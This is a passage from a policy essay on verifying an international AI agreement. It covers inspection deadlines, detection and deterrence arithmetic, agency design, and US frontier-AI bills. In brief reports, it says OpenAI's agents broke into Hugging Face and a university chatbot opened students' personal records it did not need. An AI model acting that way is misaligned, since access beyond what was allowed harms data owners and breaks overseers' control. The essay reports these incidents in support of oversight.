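If doubts remain, the agency asks for more access than it normally has. At a declared site, the operator's own employees might check the code first. Inspectors would read it only if that check didn't resolve the doubts, because letting them read it exposes trade secrets. At the warehouse, the agency would need a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's governing council approves one, the government must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the building and search anyone who leaves. The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections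 a year in any one country.

Even short notice of an inspection can help a cheater. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to a US House committee in 2025, cited reports that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection used copied serial numbers to disguise missing servers. Hiding a large site would be harder, since 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which someone would have to get past the people watching the gates.

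The agency can also demand that an operator switch off its clusters during an investigation. This stops any violation on those chips, but not on chips the agency hasn't found. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 H100s idle would cost about $4.8 million a day.

The last step is a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for uncertain cases, so that a state can't carry out a serious violation as a series of doubtful ones. Suppose an agency finds ten unrelated irregularities, each with a 30% chance of being deliberate. It can't be confident that any particular one is deliberate, but the chance that all ten are innocent is below 3%.

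### False alarms

Screening buildings has the same weakness as lie detectors: when very few are guilty, most of those flagged are innocent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency screens 10,000 buildings, of which one is a covert site. The test flags a covert site 95% of the time and an innocent building 2% of the time, so it flags about 200 innocent buildings. Therefore:

chance that a flagged building is the covert site = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 200) ≈ 0.5%

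Under the draft treaty's limit, foreign inspectors would need ten years to visit all the flagged buildings. Requiring a second signal would shorten the list, provided its errors have different causes from the first signal's. The table uses the same error rates for every signal.

| Buildings the agency follows up | Chance of flagging the covert site | Innocent buildings flagged | Chance that a flagged building is the covert site |
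|---|---|---|---|
| Those with one signal | 95% | 200 | 0.5% |
| Those with two independent signals | 90% | 4 | 18% |
| Those with three independent signals | 86% | 0.1 | 91% |
| Those with either of two independent signals | 99.8% | 396 | 0.25% |
| Those with two signals that share a cause | 95% | 180 | 0.5% |

If the agency visited only buildings that set off both of two independent signals, it would have about five to visit instead of 200, but it would miss the covert site 10% of the time instead of 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods to raise the chance of detection. This works if the agency follows up buildings that set off either signal, but doing so would nearly double the number of false alarms.

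In the last row, the signals have a common cause. A bakery that works all night is warm on a thermal image and also has a steady electricity load. The second signal confirms 90% of the first one's false alarms, so the agency learns almost nothing from it. Two informants who heard the same rumour would be equally unhelpful. A record of missing chips would be much better evidence, because a bakery can't cause a gap in Nvidia's delivery records.

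Real screening would face the same problem. If a covert project had 131 sites, each with its own meter, a screen for steady electricity use might flag all of them along with about 7,000 ordinary buildings, an estimate based on Parshall's data. Fewer than 2% of the flagged buildings would then be covert. Foreign inspectors making 20 visits a year would need more than 350 years to check them all.

### Detecting a violation in time

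An alarm that arrives after a covert project has finished is of limited use. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a system which detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". To prevent the result, the agency needs:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

The draft treaty's deadlines allow five days for an explanation and one day for access. If the council needs another four days to decide, the response takes ten days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so inspectors would have to detect it within the first 19 days.

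Visits on a fixed schedule are easy to avoid, because an operator can start the day after inspectors leave. If visits come at random times, and inspectors always recognise a violation when they see one, then:

chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−(breakout time − response time) ÷ average interval between visits)

The table applies this to a covert run of 10^26 FLOP at a site that inspectors visit, treating the training time as the breakout time.

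| Chips used for the run | Training time | Visits every 365 days | Every 90 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit arithmetic | 15 days | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit arithmetic | 29 days | 5% | 19% | 47% |
| 10,000 H100s, 16-bit arithmetic | 290 days | 54% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Quarterly visits would be a good check on a site with 10,000 chips but a poor one on a site with 100,000. Under the draft treaty, governments update their chip registers every 90 days, which is long enough for the larger site to finish three of the 29-day runs. Large sites therefore need continuous monitoring, such as power sensors or resident inspectors.

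Breakout time can also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one of them six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, the same breakout would take 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months after two. An agency that needed ten months to detect the breakout would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, but any pause that lets hardware accumulate will have this problem.

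### When cheating pays

An agency doesn't have to catch every violation if the risk of being caught puts governments off. Let p be the chance that it catches a cheat in time. The gain is how much better off the cheat is than an honest state if it succeeds, and the penalty is how much worse off it is if it fails. Cheating pays on average if:

(1 − p) × gain > p × penalty

Rearranged, this means that a rational evader cheats if:

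p < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

To deter violations, the agency has to catch more than half of them if the gain equals the penalty, and more than 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. For comparison, Allison and Herzog report that the target in IAEA modelling is a detection probability of about 90% for significant diversions of nuclear material.

In Gan's example, honest cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and a failed one 1.0. A country that cheats stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. An agency that wanted to be sure of stopping a breakout, not just deterring one, would need much better detection.

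The penalty in this model is that the other country restarts its own AI development. Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race, so carrying out the threat hurts the country that makes it. The threat is still believable in the example because waiting while the rival pulls ahead would be worse. In a real dispute, a government might hesitate. If an agency caught 90% of violations but governments acted on only half of those cases, a country that cheated would face a 45% chance of punishment.

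A state is hardest to deter from cheating when it believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others, because it then expects an enormous gain. If that gain were 99 times the penalty, the agency would have to catch more than 99% of violations to deter it. The state may also expect that nobody could punish it after it had won. Even if it is wrong about the advantage, it could still cheat, because its decision depends on the gain it expects. A state convinced that its rival is already cheating also has less to lose by doing the same.

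### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so they discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

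Neither number came from a technical calculation. Suppose seismographs recorded 20 suspicious tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test. Three random visits would have had a 15% chance of finding it, and seven visits a 35% chance. By the deterrence condition, three visits would deter cheating if the penalty were more than 5.7 times the gain, and seven would if it were more than 1.9 times. A seismologist can estimate how many earthquakes look like tests, but not how much the other side would gain by cheating or how much doubt a government should accept.

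Opponents of an agreement can use doubts about whether cheating would be detected. During the debate over a nuclear test ban, seismologists knew that a bomb in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker signal, but it was unclear how practical this was. Critics of the ban assumed that it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences for a state that was caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a hidden training run an agency must be able to detect, and how quickly.

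More inspections would not easily settle such disputes, because they also give inspectors more opportunities to spy. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of espionage leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and its rival demands even more access. Governments could slow this cycle by agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and by testing the monitoring methods together. Scientists from many countries did such work for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI negotiators will need to be much faster.

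### Who is responsible

Investigators may be certain that a violation occurred without knowing who was responsible, especially if the forbidden run took place on a rented cluster. Billing records should show who paid and which accounts started the jobs. Altered logs or disabled sensors would point towards the cloud company, because a customer would have trouble tampering with them. Evidence against a government is likely to be less direct, such as false electricity records or officials who delay inspectors.

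Tracing who owns chips can take investigators through several countries. C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia and examined the companies behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. A training run can also cross borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each government responsible for preventing the part that happens on its territory.

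Under that rule, the agency can act without first proving who gave the order. It can show the host government the evidence and ask it to stop the run. A government that quickly shuts the cluster down and hands over its records may be innocent, or it may be sacrificing a front company. A refusal is more informative. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

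### Sanctions, chip denial and force

Under the draft treaty, the council can impose extra monitoring, make a violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Sanctions can punish a government for years, but they are unlikely to stop a training run that takes 29 days.

Refusing to sell a violator more chips would limit its future projects, but the violator would keep the chips it already had and might buy more from smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than five days.

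If a government refuses to stop, other states may have to choose between accepting the result and using force. The draft permits sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. Its precedents include Stuxnet, the computer program that wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A strike on a data centre could end a training run but could not destroy copies of a finished model.

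An attack could also hit the wrong building. In the invented screening example, a government that attacked after two independent signals would be wrong more than four times in five. Even after three signals, it would be wrong about one time in eleven. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had been back in the country for less than four months, and later searches found no stockpiles. If the United States or China made a similar mistake about the other, it could start a war between nuclear powers.

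The higher a government thinks the stakes are, the less evidence it may want before it attacks. If it believes that a covert project could kill everyone, even a 1% chance that one exists might seem enough. Scher and colleagues require "credible evidence" for an attack but don't specify a probability. To prevent abuse, they require the attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the council then reviews whether the attack was justified. That review can't undo a mistaken strike, whereas an operator can switch a cluster back on after a mistaken shutdown.

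## Setting up and limiting a watchdog agency

An agency that questions governments, inspects buildings and recommends penalties needs legal powers, staff and money, and its members must agree on who controls it. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a Director-General runs a technical body with divisions for chip tracking, chip use, research, incoming intelligence, model reviews, legal matters and administration. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, appoints the Director-General, sets policy and pays the regular budget.

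| What an agency needs | What it is for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right of access | Routine visits to declared sites, short-notice visits to suspected ones | Governments will want exceptions for military sites |
| A chip ledger | Comparing factory output with what owners declare | Chips sold before the ledger began |
| Inspectors | Counting chips, checking cabling, watching transfers | The largest sites need constant attention |
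| Secured computing | Rerunning declared jobs without exposing model weights | Rival states must both trust the machines |
| Technical staff | Judging code, training methods and test results | AI companies pay far more |
| Shared intelligence | Finding undeclared sites | States protect their sources |
| A budget | Paying for all of this | A state under suspicion could withhold its share |
| A decision rule | Settling who can order an inspection | A veto protects the states most able to cheat |

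The rule for approving inspections matters most when the suspected state is powerful. Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Council, so China or the United States could block an inspection of a site on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it within 12 hours. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

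Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the violator. They propose that unusual compute readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help, but members would still argue over how unusual a reading must be, and a sensitive trigger would soon use up the 20 inspections a year that the draft allows in each country.

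### Who inspected under past treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and their 99 compliance mechanisms. They sorted the mechanisms by whether the inspecting is done by member states, an organisation the treaty creates, or an existing organisation. In bilateral treaties, institutions did the inspecting in 4.9% of cases, and states inspected each other in the rest. In multilateral treaties, institutions did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases.

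Two countries can inspect each other directly. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Mutual inspection would be difficult among a hundred countries, and a neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

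Treaties with institutional inspectors also provided for remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of treaties under which states inspected each other.

The numbers behind this comparison are small. If every mechanism is either bilateral or multilateral, the published percentages imply that institutions inspect in 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, 21 in all. As an invented example, if 9 of those 21 included remote monitoring, compared with 4 of 75 in which states inspected each other, the first rate would be about 8 times the second. One more case among the 75 would lower that ratio to 6.4.

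Washington and Moscow also watched each other with their own satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues treat these separately, as national technical means, and found that all ten clauses against interfering with them were in bilateral treaties. The finding is therefore weak evidence that institutions watch more closely than rival states do, but better evidence that an agency without spy satellites has to install its own equipment.

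### Staff and money

The closest models are the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The counts of OPCW inspectors and IAEA visits in the table come from Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The other figures are approximate totals for recent years.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,500 | About 500, including about 100 inspectors |
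| Yearly budget | Over €400 million, more than a third of it for nuclear verification | Roughly €80 million |
| Yearly inspections | About 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites | About 240 at chemical companies in a typical year before 2020 |

The IAEA averages one visit per site every 158 days. If an AI agency made random visits at that rate and needed ten days to respond, it would have about an 11% chance of stopping a 29-day training run.

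Keeping inspectors at the largest sites all the time would take a lot of staff. Placing thirty inspectors, as at Votkinsk, at each of fifty large data centres would take 1,500 people. If the United States and China each sent a full team to every site, the total would be 3,000, more than the IAEA employs for all its work.

Specialists will be harder to find than guards and auditors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Two hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about as much as the whole OPCW. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, which drives experienced people away. A similar limit at an AI agency would send its engineers back to the companies they had inspected, and some might be lenient when inspecting a future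 employer.

Funding the agency is a smaller problem. At $2 an hour, renting the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $350 billion. An agency with a budget of $500 million, more than the IAEA's regular budget, would add about 0.14% to that cost.

### Three designs

| | Mutual US–China inspection | Coalition body, as in the draft treaty | Universal UN agency |
|---|---|---|---|
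| Access | Sites in the two countries only | Sites in all member states, but either power can block a challenge inspection | Potentially everywhere, on terms that reluctant states will accept |
| Speed | Fast to set up and to act | Deadlines of hours and days, if the two powers agree | Years of negotiation, then decisions by a large board |
| Trust | Each side believes its own inspectors, and other countries have to take their word | Both powers check everything, and other members have no vote | Findings are hardest to dismiss as one side's propaganda |
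| Capture | The two could agree to overlook each other's projects | The same risk, and the same two governments pay the bills | Blocs of states can bargain over posts, budgets and findings |

Mutual inspection would be the quickest to start because it needs only two countries to sign and no new organisation. It would miss a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia or an American company's in the Gulf, unless the host countries joined. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral arrangements insufficient for AI and propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, that relies mainly on continuous monitoring.

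The coalition body keeps most of the advantages of mutual inspection, because the United States and China would still check each other independently. It could also act before the Council had voted. Its main flaw is that challenge inspections require consensus. Members could fix this by letting an inspection proceed unless both powers objected.

A UN agency would have the best claim to represent everyone, but its prospects are poor. At the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. A UN agency without the United States could not inspect most of the world's largest data centres.

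The history of the nuclear test ban is a little more hopeful. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, but its monitoring network, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at 337 facilities, already operates. Governments could likewise build a shared system for monitoring AI before agreeing on who would enforce the rules. The most likely path is probably mutual inspection first, then a coalition body as other chip-owning countries join, with a UN role in publishing results.

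### National regulators

An international agency would depend on national regulators, whatever its design. The IAEA similarly relies on each country to keep accounts of its nuclear material and report them, and inspectors check the reports. For AI, a national regulator would license large sites, keep the local chip register and receive incident reports. The international agency would compare the regulator's records with factory records and inspect a sample, in case the regulator was negligent or its government was lying.

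National rules can come before any treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and extend it abroad. They add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models available to copy would be less capable and there would be fewer advances to steal. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

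The main American bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, backed in July 2026. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the heavier duties that larger developers would have, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. These duties concern models and accidents, so a regulator would not learn from them how many chips a company owns or where they are.

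Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include rules on containing models and called for a committee to take it up in September. The bill was still before Congress in October, when Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially.

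Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in harm, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that outside evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

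Safety advocates objected to several parts of the draft:

- **Evaluators.** The FRONTIER Act has standards and licensing for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- **The court test.** Judges would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell them to weigh the harm of leaving it available.
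- **State powers.** Both bills would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- **Rigidity.** The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out these criticisms but credits the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company also conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite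 it.

The court test is reasonable because it would protect a company from an official with a grudge, and export controls had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The rules for evaluators are harder to defend. A watchdog agency would often have to rely on evaluators' reports about models its own staff had never seen, and a clean report means little if the evaluator needs no qualifications and the developer can hire a more lenient one next year.

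AI companies have since asked for more regulation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. In November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five large developers and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

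Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to introduce it again.

### Spying, stolen models and abuse of power

Governments have used inspections to spy. In January 1999, American officials said that US intelligence agents had worked undercover on UN weapons-inspection teams in Iraq.

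The draft treaty has several safeguards against inspections exposing secrets. The inspected country must approve the members of a challenge inspection team. At training sites, inspectors can't take away data or storage devices, and the agency's staff can see training data only under supervision, with a log kept of what they open. But the technical body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. That reassures two rivals who don't trust its staff, but it means a French developer would reveal its methods to the governments of its main competitors. Members could limit this exposure by sharing only the result of a check unless the developer failed it.

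The draft lets the technical body ask for copies of a model's weights during and after training. If it kept them, a single break-in could expose the work of many companies. The loss would be modest under the draft's strict training limits, since new models would be weaker than today's best, but severe under looser limits. The draft also lets officials test models at a developer's own monitored site, without keeping copies.

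Concentration of power is a more difficult objection. Two governments would decide who may own large numbers of AI chips and what research is legal, and the technical body could halt a training run on its own judgement. The Council can dismiss the Director-General, who may serve at most two four-year terms, and it must hold a review conference every three years. But the same two governments control these checks. Other members can attend the conference but cannot change anything.

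Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They expect that without an agreement, a private company would build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong reply for readers who think superintelligence is close, but others may object that the draft treaty, which has no end date, creates new powers to prevent something that may not happen. Adding an independent court and requiring members to renew the agreement after a fixed term would address some of these doubts with little harm to verification.

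Monitoring could also spread to ordinary computing. The draft's registration limit of 16 H100s would exempt almost all individuals at first. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to a single H100 after two and a half years, and to roughly one high-end gaming card after four years, to keep pace. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. They would restrict research so that the limit need not fall, which would protect gamers but constrain scientists. A treaty could instead forbid the agency to set the limit below a stated size, and members would accept that the rules would eventually stop working.

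### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the two countries alone would therefore gain some time, but not the decades the draft aims for.

The draft tries to put non-members at a disadvantage. Only members could own or run large amounts of AI hardware, and they would not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else. Members would have access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A non-member that still tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, and ultimately sabotage or attack.

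This pressure depends on the few places that make the chips, above all Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Denying chips works better against a country that has never had many than against one that joins the agreement, builds up a stock and leaves. A withdrawing member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and must surrender or destroy its large clusters before it leaves. A government leaving in order to build a forbidden model would have a strong reason to refuse. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and sanctions didn't stop its programme.

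Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or important data centres placed in third countries that could seize them. Either would make withdrawal less attractive, but a hidden switch would also attract hackers, and few governments would put their best computers under a rival's control.

### What could start now

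Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and asked which would suit AI. The easiest to copy is a database of public information, which a research group could build for AI without a treaty or anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it.

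National governments could also act alone. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) recommends registering frontier models before deployment, reporting incidents by a fixed deadline, and auditing companies' internal tests as well as their products. August, an AI auditor, found that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record. A duty to report such near misses would give regulators warnings that today's incident laws do not cover. Governments could add a chip register, which these proposals lack, and tell each other where their largest data centres are.

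Other parts need research first. Harack and co-authors think governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments would have to develop simple monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where sensitive tests could run in private. The team expects much less progress on verifying AI in weapons and other mobile devices, because armies won't let rivals examine them.

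Compulsory hardware inventories, inspectors at chip factories and challenge inspections would still require an agreement. Krawec rates inventories as the least feasible of three tools she discusses in detail, because companies would have to submit them to a central body with the power to demand them. Once a treaty existed, the agency could begin with the largest sites. The table shows the schedule in the draft by Scher and colleagues and how long each cluster, running at full speed, would take to complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP.

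| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Registered by | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Except for the very largest clusters, each group would be registered at about the time it could first complete a banned run, or shortly before. The treaty text gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Few governments could find all their small clusters that quickly, so negotiators would do better to write the slower schedule into the text and have inspectors inside the largest sites before the treaty takes effect.
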